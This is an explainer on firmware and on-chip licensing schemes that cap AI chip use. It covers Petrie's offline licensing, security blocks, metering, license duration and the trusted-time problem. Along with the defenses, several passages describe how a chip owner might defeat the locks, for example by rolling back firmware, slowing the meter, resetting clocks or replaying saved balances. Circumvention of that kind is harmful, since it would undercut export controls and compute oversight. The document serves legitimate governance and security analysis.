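# Firmware and on-chip licensing that caps the scale of AI workloads

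## What is a licensed AI chip, and why has it been proposed?

A licensed AI chip is a processor for training and running AI models that works only while it holds a current, digitally signed permission from an outside body. Two American research institutes proposed the idea in January 2024, mainly as a way to enforce export controls. Other researchers have since worked out designs for it, and some would use it to limit the size of AI training jobs.

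Take a company that runs 20,000 such chips in one data center. Each chip holds an operating license, a small signed file that permits a stated amount of work, and the chip subtracts from that allowance as it computes. When the allowances run low, the company asks for new licenses. The license issuer might be a regulator, a manufacturer or a group of governments. It has just learned from an inspection that some of the company's chips have gone missing, and it turns the request down. Nobody sends a shutdown command and nobody seizes any equipment. The allowances run out over the next few days and the chips stop. The company is hypothetical, but the sequence follows the scheme that Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, laid out under the name "offline licensing". (An operating license is a file for the chip to read. It has nothing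 to do with an export license, which is a government's permission to ship goods abroad.)

### Chips, clusters and the size of a run

An AI chip, or accelerator, is built to multiply and add large grids of numbers very fast. GPUs such as Nvidia's H100 are the best-known kind. Training a model means repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until the model's outputs fit the example data. A single chip would need centuries to train the largest models, so developers split the work across many chips. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what a leading developer uses. Each chip takes a share of the data or of the model, and after each small step the chips exchange results so that they can begin the next step in agreement. The links that carry these results are called the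 interconnect, and they have to be very fast.

The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, and the sum is simple:

run size = number of chips × useful FLOP per chip per second × seconds

Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, roughly 40 percent of an H100's peak speed. "Useful" excludes the time chips spend waiting for data or for one another. At that rate, 100,000 chips running for 90 days perform about 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The example cluster would pass that threshold on its 29th day, and a cluster one tenth the size would pass it after 289 days. Developers can make up for having fewer chips by running them longer, which is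 a problem for any rule that counts only chips.

### How a chip tells a real license from a fake

The license relies on a public-key signature. The issuer holds a secret number, the signing key, and uses it to compute a signature from the exact contents of the license. Anyone with the matching public key can check that signature but can't use the key to create a new one. If an owner changes even one digit of the allowance, the check fails. The chip needs to store only the public key. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) points out that an owner who scanned the whole chip would therefore find no secret with which to forge a license.

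Besides forging a license, an owner could get around the lock by tampering with the code that checks licenses. In the design that would be quickest to deploy, that code is part of the firmware, the low-level software stored with a chip that starts it and controls its basic functions. An owner who could load firmware that skips this check would not need a license.

Secure boot prevents that. The manufacturer signs each firmware release, and at start-up the chip checks the signature and will not run altered code. But an owner might still have a validly signed release from before the license check existed. Rollback protection blocks such releases with a counter on the chip that records the lowest version it may load and can only increase.

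The counter needs memory that the chip's owner cannot roll back. One-time-programmable memory meets this need because it consists of tiny on-chip fuses (eFuses or antifuses) that a manufacturer or the chip itself can write once and nobody can reset. Petrie guesses in his firmware paper that a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits of this memory.

The issuer also has to confirm that the owner has installed the new firmware and raised the counter. It can do this through attestation, in which the chip reports its identity, firmware and settings and signs the report with its own private key. Unlike license checking, attestation therefore depends on a secret inside hardware that the owner controls.

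Manufacturers already build much of the technology that licensing needs into their products. Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot and rollback protection, from which Petrie infers that the chip has the essential features for firmware-based licensing, although public documents do not show how much fuse memory is free. Most of these features exist to protect the owner from intruders, but under a licensing scheme the most likely attacker is the owner, who can take the chip to a laboratory. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), accepts that commercial versions of these features generally do not withstand a well-funded attacker with physical access.

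### Why the chips stop by default

A remote off switch, a seemingly simpler alternative to licensing, would let chips run freely until an emergency, but it works only if its signal reaches the chip. The people with the most reason to fear that signal control the building, and they can unplug the network cable or put the machine in a shielded room. Petrie concludes in his 2025 design that there is no reliable way to send such a signal to chips in unknown places with no internet connection.

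The designs therefore require a chip to receive a fresh license to keep running, rather than letting it run until it receives a command to stop. An owner can easily block messages to the chip but cannot forge the signature on a license, so blocking messages only ensures that the chip stops when its current license expires. A smuggler who disconnects a chip also prevents it from renewing its license. The issuer can stop the chip without knowing where it is, simply by not issuing the next license.

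The same default also affects owners who have broken no rule. If the issuer's servers fail, or an attacker cuts the connection, the chips' licenses run out just as they would after a refusal. Petrie proposes licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore contact, with satellite links or hand-carried storage devices as a fallback. This would help owners during an outage, but not an owner whom the issuer has refused by mistake or for political reasons. Such lockouts are a large part of chip makers' and buyers' objections.

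### Four powers that are easy to confuse

People use terms such as "kill switch" and "on-chip governance" for several different things. A government might want any of four powers over AI chips, and a chip can provide one without the others.

The mildest measure is location verification, which usually works by timing how long a chip takes to respond to a server in a known place. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick response proves that the chip is nearby. In the example above, location verification could have shown the issuer that chips had left the data center, but it would not have stopped them from working. The difference between locating chips and disabling them has mattered to lawmakers. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a draft of the US Chip Security Act that avoids mandatory kill switches and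 leaves throttling for a later feasibility study.

An operating license gives only the power to switch a chip off. While any allowance remains, the chip passes the license check whether its owner uses it for weather forecasts or as one of 100,000 chips in the world's largest training run. Petrie says his firmware design aims to enable or disable chips and leaves finer control for later.

Another approach restricts the interconnect to limit how many chips can work together. In one version, the fixed set, the chips in a group accept fast connections only from one another. This makes a giant cluster hard to assemble without affecting small jobs. However, it does not limit how long a cluster can run, and by the arithmetic above, a permitted cluster of 10,000 chips still reaches 10^26 FLOP in 289 days.

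Limiting the size of a run is the most demanding of the four. It requires adding up the work of every chip that contributed to one model, over months, through pauses and restarts, and perhaps across several buildings. No single chip has that information. A license that meters each chip separately measures only that chip's total work, which the owner can divide among many small models or use entirely for one.

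A government could combine these powers. For example, the issuer might renew licenses only for chips whose location it can verify, and CNAS suggests withholding operating licenses from owners who refuse a legally required check. The issuer would still enforce such a scheme through the license, using the location reading only to decide whom to refuse.

A stock ceiling limits the total number, or total computing power, of AI chips that a party or the world may hold. A per-run cap limits the computation used to train one model. Neither limit can replace the other. A country under a stock ceiling of 100,000 H100s could put every chip on one training run for a year and reach about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, more than twelve times the old US reporting threshold. With a per-run cap of 10^26 FLOP and no stock ceiling, it could use those same chips to train a model at the cap every 29 days, and buy more chips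 to train others at the same time.

### Where the proposals came from

The proposals assume that hardware is the right place to intervene. Chips are physical objects, and a few companies make nearly all of the advanced ones, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy and send anywhere. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) argue that intervening there is feasible, and note that the computation used to train leading systems had grown by a factor of 350 million in 13 years. A rule on AI chips would also not affect most electronics. High-end data center AI chips made up less than 0.00025 percent of all chips produced in 2023, according to figures that O'Gara and colleagues cite.

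US export controls were the immediate reason for the proposal. In October 2022 the US Department of Commerce imposed sweeping controls on exports of AI chips to China, and it tightened them a year later. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024) describes the problems that followed. Officials could not reliably tell who held a chip after export. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors and then shipped them to China. Because officials knew little about who was using the chips or for what, they also had to apply the controls to harmless and harmful buyers alike.

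With the October 2023 update, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for technical help with hardware that could "limit training of large dual-use AI foundation models with capabilities of concern", according to the request as quoted by CNAS. BIS said it could then exempt chips with such hardware from the controls.

Two detailed proposals appeared within ten days of each other in January 2024. The first, *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers, proposed a hardened security module for every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, its operating license was valid. The second, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, was written by Gabriel Kulp and six colleagues for the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. Its subtitle refers to technical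 solutions "to exempt items" under two export control classifications, the exchange BIS had offered. The abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *RAND's research on Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, mentions two mechanisms for limiting the use of US-designed chips. O'Gara and colleagues credit the RAND paper with a licensing proposal and the fixed set.

The BIS request offered relief from export controls in return for a limit on training. This combined two purposes, controlling exports and limiting training, that call for rather different chips.

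Export enforcement aims to control who holds a chip and keep it from smugglers and front companies, so a simple on/off lock is enough. One government can run the scheme, and only exported chips need the lock. Chip makers also have a reason to cooperate if the lock opens markets that would otherwise be closed to them. That reason weakens when governments loosen export controls without requiring the lock. IST's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that in January 2026 BIS formalized a decision to permit exports of Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips to China.

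A leading AI company would own its chips lawfully and have valid licenses for all of them, so limiting frontier training means restricting how it uses them. Licensing would have to cover chips at home as well as abroad, and if rival states are to rely on it, none of them can be the sole issuer. CNAS treats such limits as a later application, tied to future regulations or international agreements. Petrie suggests that regulators could broadly delay new licenses in an emergency, if a frontier system showed very dangerous capabilities. But with an on-or-off license, that would stop a hospital's image analysis along with the training run. A standing rule would need a license that depends on the computation being run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), in which a separate processor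 beside each AI chip could require a license only for computations above a set size.

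## How would a chip check its license and stop without one?

The simplest operating license sets only how long one particular chip may run, regardless of what it computes. Any lock of this kind has three parts, which O'Gara and colleagues adopt from the RAND report: the license, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that slows or stops the chip once it has used up its allowance. Petrie's 2024 design keeps these parts in firmware, so that a manufacturer could add them to chips it has already sold. Petrie's September 2025 design builds them into the circuits of a new chip and repeats them thousands of times.

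### The license file

In the firmware design a license is a small file for a single chip. The example that Petrie gives has four items:

- a device ID, which identifies the chip
- a license ID, a number higher than that of any license the chip has used before
- an allowance, in this case 10^15 clock cycles
- the issuer's signature over the other three.

The license includes a device ID because files are easy to copy. Otherwise, the company with 20,000 chips could obtain one license and load it onto all of them. The chip compares the ID in the file with its own and rejects a mismatch, and the owner can't edit the file without invalidating the signature. The chip's own ID therefore has to be very hard to change, though the owner must be able to read it to request a license. For a chip that left the factory without an ID, Petrie suggests generating a random one and storing it in secure memory.

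To get licenses, the owner collects the device IDs and sends them to the issuer, in the simplest case by email. The issuer signs a license for each approved chip, and the manufacturer's existing servers could deliver the files. The chips don't need a network connection. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes carrying licenses to isolated machines on a physical drive.

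### From power-on to halt

The license check starts only after secure boot has confirmed the manufacturer's signature on the firmware. This order matters because the firmware contains the issuer's public key, which an owner could otherwise replace with one of his own. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. It looks in its local storage for a license. The storage can hold several, so that a busy chip need not stop between one and the next.
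2. It checks that the device ID matches its own, that the license ID is higher than the highest it has used, that the allowance is a sensible number (not negative, for instance), and that the signature fits both the contents and the issuer's public key.
3. If no license passes, the chip sends an error message with a request for more and performs no computations.
4. If one passes, the chip writes the license ID into secure memory, which marks that license as used, and adds the allowance to its meter.
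5. The owner can now use the chip normally. The meter falls as clock cycles go by.
6. When the meter reaches zero, the chip halts and returns to the first step.

An approved owner should hardly notice the licensing process, since software could handle most of the requests and deliveries. One nuisance is that switching off a chip forfeits any allowance left in its meter.

Petrie specifies the license much more closely than the other two parts of the lock. He notes that an owner might find a way to run the chip that avoids the comparison between meter and allowance, and he proposes tying that comparison to operations that happen often and are hard to disable. He writes only that the halt's defenses will depend on the implementation. Chip makers do not publish the details of their architectures, so he could say little more, but this leaves much of the engineering to the manufacturer, including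 the choice of which circuit stops the work.

A chip without a valid license could slow down instead of stopping completely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes the RAND version, in which an unlicensed GPU falls to 1 percent of its performance. At that speed, the earlier example cluster of 100,000 chips would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP instead of 29 days, but small jobs could still finish.

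### Why count clock cycles?

A chip's clock is a regular electrical pulse that keeps its circuits in step. At 1.7 billion pulses per second, Petrie's example license lasts

10^15 cycles ÷ (1.7 × 10^9 cycles per second) ≈ 588,000 seconds ≈ 6.8 days.

How long the license lasts depends on the chip's clock speed. In its product brief for the H100 NVL, a plug-in card version of the H100, Nvidia (2024) lists a base speed of 1,080 MHz and a boost speed of 1,785 MHz. The same license would last 10.7 days at the base speed and 6.5 days at the boost speed.

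Petrie gives four reasons for counting cycles. They are the closest stand-in for the time a chip spends in use, which he considers a simple basis for regulation. Every AI chip can count them. Many chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. And no finer measure is necessary, since the aim is only to enable or disable chips. Counting cycles also means the chip doesn't have to keep track of the date. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* mentions an expiration date as a possible item in a license, but an isolated chip could enforce one only if it had a clock its owner could not set back.

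The drawback of counting cycles is that the amount of work done per cycle varies. At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, an H100 performs about 235,000 useful operations per cycle. A newer chip that performed twice as many would do twice the work under the same license, so an issuer who wanted to limit the amount of computation would have to set a separate allowance for each chip model. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes counting FLOP directly instead. O'Gara and colleagues list alternatives that include energy and the volume of data that a chip sends to memory or to other chips. They note that tracking several quantities at once would make tampering harder and let regulators shift their attention if the inputs that matter for AI change.

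### What the H100 already has

Petrie ranks two hardware features as highly important for the firmware design: firmware verification with rollback protection, and memory that keeps its contents without power and that an owner can't easily rewrite. The chip needs this memory to store its ID and the record of used licenses. He ranks attestation, redundant meters and protection against physical tampering second.

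Nvidia's public documents cover the first feature fairly well. A device called the CEC handles secure boot and rollback protection, and according to the product brief it can also revoke old keys and provide remote attestation. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) says that the hardware prevents any change to the firmware between loading and the next reset. Without this protection, an owner could start the chip with genuine firmware and then remove the license check from the running copy.

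The evidence for the second feature is indirect. Petrie's inference from rollback protection establishes only that the chip has some secure memory. A licensing scheme also needs free space in that memory and firmware that can write to it during ordinary use, each time the chip accepts a new license. The brief's description of the security features does not mention either of these, or a usage meter that could halt the chip.

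The H100 has counters that could serve as a meter. Ansari, drawing on the RAND report, lists counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and traffic on the chip's links. He rates them as the cheapest basis for metering but also the weakest against a determined owner, because firmware interfaces expose them and their designers meant them for debugging. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that Nvidia disables performance counters in the chip's confidential mode, which hides a customer's data from whoever runs the server, because the counters could reveal what the customer is doing. A license meter built on those counters would need an exception to work in that mode.

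Licensing also depends on which parts of a card do the checking. The CEC is a separate chip on the circuit board. According to an answer in the Nvidia developer forum thread *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?*, the H100 authenticates its firmware twice, first through the CEC and then through start-up code on the GPU itself. During a CEC shortage, Nvidia offered versions of the A100 and several related cards without the chip, all from the generation before the H100. Nvidia's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC* states that these cards kept secure boot and rollback protection but lost firmware attestation and key revocation. An owner could install licensing firmware on such a card but could not use firmware attestation to prove it to the issuer.

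In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) pieced together how Nvidia's confidential mode works and described the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. So probably only Nvidia can say whether an H100 has room to record used licenses.

If the chip has no room to record which licenses it has used, Petrie proposes a fallback. Each time the chip starts, it generates a request containing a random number, and the issuer signs that request. The signed reply doesn't work for any later request, so the chip doesn't need to remember used licenses. However, the system is more complicated, and the chip has to reach the issuer at every start. His second design always uses this exchange.

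### Thousands of locks on one chip

In the 2025 design, a small circuit that Petrie calls a security block checks the license. A chip would contain thousands of these independent blocks. Each has its own allowance and controls one small piece of logic that the chip cannot work without.

When the chip powers on, every block has an allowance of zero. A random number generator in each block produces a 128-bit nonce, and a controller elsewhere on the chip collects the nonces and sends them to the issuer, most likely through the owner. If the issuer approves, it signs a license for each nonce, and the controller returns each license to its block. The block checks the signature against the issuer's public key and, if the license is genuine and matches its nonce, raises its allowance by the amount stated in the license. The allowance falls by one with each operation the block permits, and when it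 reaches zero, the block shuts off the logic it controls.

The controller doesn't need strong protection. An owner who tampered with it could make it lose licenses or send them to the wrong blocks, but that would only stop his own chip. He couldn't use it to forge a license, because each block checks the signature itself. The factory builds the public key into the circuit's wiring, whereas the firmware design keeps it in an updatable file.

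Old licenses cannot be reused as long as the nonces do not repeat. Suppose a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, used two licenses per block per day for five years. The issuer would sign about 3.65 × 10^13 licenses. There are 2^128 possible nonces, so the chance that a new one matches any old one is about 10^-25.

Petrie leaves open what each block should control, provided that the chip can't work properly without it. Some blocks could perform additions, and others could route data. In his minimal example, a switch reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left if the bit is 0 and right if it is 1. Designers could place the blocks where signals have time to spare, so that the blocks don't slow the chip. They would also have to audit the layout to ensure that every route through the chip passes through several blocks. Otherwise, an owner could rewrite the software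 to use only routes that no block controls. To run chips without licenses, the owner would have to defeat most of the blocks on each one without damaging the logic next to them.

Nearly all of a block's size comes from the signature check. Petrie cites a compact circuit for a standard signature method (ECDSA) that needs fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that makes 36,000 transistors, which he rounds up to 40,000 for the whole block. The random number generator adds very little; one published design uses about 70 transistors. For a chip the size of an H100, with 80 billion transistors, the sum is

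10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors, and 400 million ÷ 80 billion = 0.5 percent.

This figure, which Petrie presents as a share of the chip's area, is actually a share of its transistors, and it leaves out the wiring that would connect 10,000 blocks to the controller. Even if the true figure were several times higher, the added circuitry would take up little area. The work of fitting thousands of extra circuits into a crowded layout could be a bigger problem, and Petrie acknowledges that they might complicate the physical design.

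Identical blocks would share any hidden flaw, so he also sketches three variants to mix in among them:

- A block without a random number generator makes its nonces from a fixed block ID and a counter. It writes one fuse bit for each license, and about 2,000 bits would last five years of daily licenses.
- Another variant replaces the public-key signature with a secret key that the block shares with the issuer, in case quantum computers break the usual signature methods.
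- The last uses no cryptography. The block and the issuer share 10,000 secret bits, each nonce asks for 50 of them, and a valid license has to supply the right ones. After about 100 licenses, up to half of the secret would be exposed. A forger would know about 25 of the 50 bits in a new request and have to guess the rest, which means about 2^25 attempts. With a forced delay of one second per attempt, that takes roughly a year.

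Unlike the main design, the second and third variants store secrets on the chip that an owner might extract. Petrie proposes making those secrets unique, so that a secret found by scanning one block would not unlock many others.

### How the two designs compare

Both designs exist only on paper, and no public report of a working prototype of either had turned up by October 2026. Ansari's survey places hardware-embedded off-switches in a tier for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. He considers cryptographic licensing that builds on existing commercial security features a near-term prospect, but not if it has to withstand a state with physical access to the chips.

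The firmware design's great advantage is that it could be deployed quickly. Petrie roughly estimated in 2024 that developers could have a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year, including to chips already in use. He thought it would probably be simpler than the limit on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia built in 2021, because the firmware would not have to distinguish between kinds of workload. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says only that licenses on current chips "may be possible" through firmware updates and secure boot. Security blocks can't be added to existing chips, so they would require a leading chip designer's cooperation and then years to develop a new chip.

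In return, the blocks remove several single points of failure. In the firmware design, one program checks the license, and an owner who gets past it has beaten the lock. If the manufacturer signs and publishes a single flawed version, that could be enough, because an owner can keep exploiting the flaw for as long as he avoids the update that would block it. The new design makes him repeat his attack thousands of times on each chip. Ansari objects that the blocks lie exposed across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof enclosure.

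But some failures would still affect all the blocks at once. If the issuer's key were stolen, every block would accept licenses signed with it, unless the designers had given different blocks different keys. A design error in the main type of block would be present in every copy, and would generally be harder to fix than an error in firmware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that manufacturers can fix some firmware flaws after a sale but typically can't fix hardware flaws, and that replacing chips with bad security features could mean replacing millions of expensive ones. Petrie also warns that faulty blocks could stop a legitimate owner's chips, though he believes standard chip-component testing would reduce the risk.

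The two designs also fail differently when a license runs out. The firmware halts the whole chip and sends an error message. In the other design, each block counts only its own operations, so the busiest blocks would use up their allowances first, and the chip might produce wrong results before it stopped altogether. An honest owner would want software that monitored the allowances and paused the job in time, but Petrie's paper does not describe any.

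In 2024 Petrie expected a later hardware lock to use licenses with the same structure as the firmware version, so that governments could set up the approval process once and keep it. The approval decision would carry over, but the hardware lock would require far more signatures. With the example license, a company with 100,000 chips would need about 15,000 signatures a day. With a hardware lock that has 10,000 blocks per chip and uses two licenses per block per day, the company would need two billion a day, or about 23,000 every second. The nonces also have to be sent out of the data center. Petrie estimates about 10 kilobytes of them, presumably per chip, which is close to what 1,000 blocks would produce; 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. He accepts that operators of isolated data centers may worry that such a channel could also carry stolen data.

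### What an on/off lock cannot limit

Neither lock measures the size of a job. At the useful speed assumed earlier, one of Petrie's example licenses covers about 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP. A developer who trains one model with 10^26 FLOP on 100,000 chips would use about 425,000 such licenses in 29 days. A hundred unrelated companies with 1,000 chips each would use the same number in the same time. The issuer would know that one owner had applied for licenses for 100,000 chips and could ask on the application form what they were for, but nothing on the chip would check the answer.

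Counting FLOP instead of cycles would not change this. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* argues that a finite FLOP budget on each chip ensures that training runs above a certain scale need renewed permission. But that scale depends on how many chips take part. If the issuer gives every chip 10^21 FLOP before it must renew, a thousand chips can put 10^24 FLOP into one model without renewing, 100,000 chips can put in 10^26, and a million can put in 10^27. The issuer could shrink the budget until even the largest cluster had to renew early, but then every small user would have to renew just as often.

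The issuer could also make the lock more selective. Petrie and colleagues point out that a license requirement covering all use of a chip is in effect a remote off switch, and they suggest always allowing a basic set of safe actions. The chip would need a way to recognize those actions, which the plain lock lacks. Petrie leaves such control to future work. He imagines licenses that permit computation only with specific model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and blocks that keep a signed record of what they have allowed.

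## How long should a license last, and how would an offline chip keep count?

When an issuer stops renewing licenses, the owner can still use up whatever allowance the chips already hold:

remaining computation = number of chips × useful FLOP per chip per second × seconds of license left

At the useful speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, the results for the 100,000-chip cluster and the 2,400 chips in the Malaysian smuggling case are as follows.

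| License time left | 100,000 chips | 2,400 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 1 day | 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP | 8.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 7 days | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| 30 days | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |

With thirty days left on the license, the owner of the large cluster could begin a new training run on the day of the refusal and still reach the old US reporting threshold. A smuggler with 2,400 chips could do less computation in thirty days than the large cluster does in one. So an issuer could safely give small owners longer licenses, as long as they don't pool their chips.

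These figures assume that every chip has just renewed its license. If chips renewed on different days, the average chip would have only half its license left, and the cluster would shrink daily as licenses expired. But an owner who planned to break a rule could renew every license the day before.

A shorter license reduces how long a violator can keep running a chip after the issuer refuses to renew, but it doesn't help the issuer detect the violation. If inspectors visit every three months, a missing chip may run for most of that time before anyone notices, and cutting the license from seven days to one would stop it at most six days sooner. Very short licenses are mainly useful to an issuer who expects to learn of a danger quickly and act on it within hours.

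Long licenses protect honest owners from network failures and from breakdowns at the issuer, which could otherwise stop many chips at once. They also reduce paperwork. O'Gara and colleagues list how much work each license should allow as an open research question. Petrie suggests licenses that last for days, which seems about right for a cluster of 100,000 chips. A week-long license would give engineers time to repair a connection or send a courier, and an owner who was refused a renewal could perform about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP before the license ran out.

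Software companies also have to choose how long a license lasts. Inductive Automation's *Leased Licensing*, a manual page from a maker of industrial control software, describes a program that tries to renew its license every hour and, by default, keeps working for four hours if it can't. A license can therefore be renewed more often than it would otherwise expire. A chip that renewed a seven-day license every day would have at least six days left when an outage began, and could run for at most seven days after a renewal was refused.

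Renewing a license before it expires works only if each renewal resets the time left. Inductive Automation's timer does this, but in both of Petrie's designs a new license adds to the existing allowance. With those designs, an issuer who sent a seven-day license every day would soon authorize months of computation.

An issuer could also slow chips at expiry instead of stopping them. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on restricting access to AI models, mentions this option too. If expired chips ran at 1 percent speed, as in the RAND version, honest owners could keep some small jobs going, so the issuer could make licenses shorter. The large cluster would gain only about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP a day.

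### Licenses with an end date

A license could expire on a calendar date, after a number of clock cycles or after a number of completed operations. A date is the simplest rule to understand but the hardest for an isolated chip to enforce, because the chip's real-time clock must resist being set back and keep running when the rest of the machine is off. O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a battery inside the chip's protective enclosure to power the clock through reboots, shipping and storage. With a calendar date, an owner whose cluster was down for a week of repairs would lose a week of license.

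A slightly slow clock would do limited harm. If it lost 10 percent, a thirty-day license would last 33 days, which would give the large cluster about 10^25 extra FLOP. Resetting the clock would do much more harm, because an owner who could turn it back one day every day would never reach the end date. A fast clock would stop an honest owner's chip too early.

O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner might change the clock's speed by altering the temperature or the power supply. They propose recalibrating the clock constantly and, if the sensors detect something odd, responding protectively, for example by deleting the chip's private keys. That seems harsh if the sensor is merely faulty, because a chip without those keys can no longer prove its identity to the issuer.

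Computer scientists have worked on a similar problem in ordinary processors. Many of these contain a trusted execution environment, an isolated area that protects a program and its data even from the machine's operating system, but usually doesn't protect the program's source of time. Intel processors, for instance, have a timestamp counter that ticks at a fixed rate regardless of core speed. *TriHaRd* (2025), a paper on trusted time, explains that the operating system can still rewrite the counter's value, and that the software that runs virtual machines can shift or rescale the readings.

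Asking a time server over the network doesn't fully solve this. *SoK* (2025), a survey of how far digital clocks can be trusted, notes that the untrusted operating system also handles the network traffic and can delay the server's messages. A chip that accepted a late message as current would set its clock behind the true time, so the owner of an expiring license would have a reason to cause the delay. Arm's TrustZone, another protected environment, has its own secure clock, but according to the survey, flaws regularly turn up in the software that protects it.

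Researchers have proposed several defenses:

- *Aurora* (2018) compares several of the machine's timers and treats any reading that runs backward as an attack.
- Fernandez, Brito and Fetzer (2023), in *Triad*, use a group of protected programs that maintain one timeline together. They designed it for places where even the company that runs the hardware may be hostile, which is also the assumption behind chip licensing. After an interruption, a program asks one of its peers for the time and turns to an outside server only if no peer can help.
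- T3E, a system described in *An Open-source Implementation and Security Analysis of Triad's TEE Trusted Time Protocol* (2025), takes its time from a separate security chip in the same machine. A program may use each timestamp only so many times and then stalls until a newer one arrives.

T3E resembles an operating license in that an owner who withholds the messages also delays his own work. It is also similarly hard to choose how long each message should last. According to the 2025 analysis, the right number of uses depends on the code, the workload and the hardware. Too low a number stalls legitimate programs, while too high a number gives an attacker room to delay the clock.

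All of this work concerns general-purpose processors, and much of it is about defending against hostile software. An AI chip's owner could also attack the clock's circuits, so an expiry date seems more useful as a second limit on a license than as the only one.

### Licenses that count work

If a license is measured in clock cycles, slowing the chip's clock makes the license last longer but doesn't give the owner any more computation, because the arithmetic slows too. To cheat, the owner would have to slow the meter alone, perhaps by tampering with the wires that lead to it.

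Comparing several clocks could expose this kind of tampering. Petrie adds that a failed comparison must have a destructive result, such as voiding the rest of the current license. Otherwise, the owner could keep trying. But honest owners would then lose their licenses to false alarms. If each chip raised one false alarm every ten years, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have about 27 a day.

A license measured in completed operations is closer to what the issuer wants to limit. The remaining computation is the sum of the unspent allowances, so clock errors don't affect it, and an idle chip uses up nothing. However, the chip has to count its arithmetic reliably, which is harder than counting clock pulses. Floating-point and integer circuits can both multiply the matrices that AI models use, so a meter on only one of them would miss work done on the other. Ordinary performance counters are also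 unsuitable because, as O'Gara and colleagues note, users can reset them. The security blocks in Petrie's 2025 design avoid the need for one central meter.

Whether the chip counts cycles or operations, its design must determine what happens to the remaining balance when the power goes off. Both of Petrie's designs discard it, which wastes any unused allowance but is safe. If the chip saved its balance in ordinary flash memory, the owner could copy the memory while the allowance was full and restore the copy whenever it ran low. Signing the saved record wouldn't prevent this, since the old copy also has a valid signature.

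O'Gara and colleagues describe a way to keep the balance, using a protected counter that can only go up. Writing to flash is slow and wears it out, so the chip can't record every operation. It could instead save the count every hour and use a capacitor (a part that stores a little electricity) to power one last save when the supply fails. Without the capacitor, an owner could repeatedly cut the power after 59 minutes, and those minutes would never be counted. To compensate, the chip could add an hour, the time between saves, to its recorded use at every start. Honest owners would then lose up to an hour of allowance per restart instead of the rest of the license.

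### What it costs to prevent reuse

Loading one license twice would double an owner's allowance, and unlimited reloading would mean the owner never needed another. The chip can prevent this by recording which licenses it has accepted or by generating a new request for each one.

The firmware design would record used licenses in the chip's spare fuses, of which there may be only tens or hundreds. If the chip burns one fuse per license and has a working life of five years, 100 spare fuses allow at most one license every 18 days, and 50 allow one every 36 days. The large cluster could perform about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in 18 days and more than 10^26 in 36.

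Restarts make the shortage of fuses worse. Switching the chip off forfeits its current license, so each restart requires a new license and burns another fuse. A chip that lost power once every two weeks would burn 130 fuses in five years on restarts alone. Petrie proposes having each license cover more work, but then the number of spare fuses determines how long licenses last, and the issuer may have to accept a longer license than it considers safe. This is a serious weakness of the firmware design on existing chips, which may not have enough fuses for week-long licenses.

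A new chip can have more bits. The counter-based version of Petrie's security block has about 2,000. Five years of daily licenses would use 1,825 of them, leaving about 175 for restarts. Each block needs its own set, so a thousand blocks would need about two million bits. Writing a bit takes a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie warns that an attacker might disable the source. The counter would then stop advancing, and the block's next request would match a license the owner already had. The block could guard against this by checking that the bit has changed before it accepts the license.

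Random nonces need almost no permanent memory, but the chip must contact the issuer and wait for a reply every time it starts, even if it was off for only a minute. After a power cut, all the chips in a 100,000-chip cluster would need new licenses at once. Petrie suggests that the issuer could immediately sign requests from chips that are already approved, but the signing service would then have to be available at all hours.

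The numbers also have to be unpredictable. If an owner could make the generator repeat earlier numbers, his old licenses would work again. Petrie proposes mixing several sources of randomness so that an attacker can't bias the result by controlling just one.

### Renewing by courier

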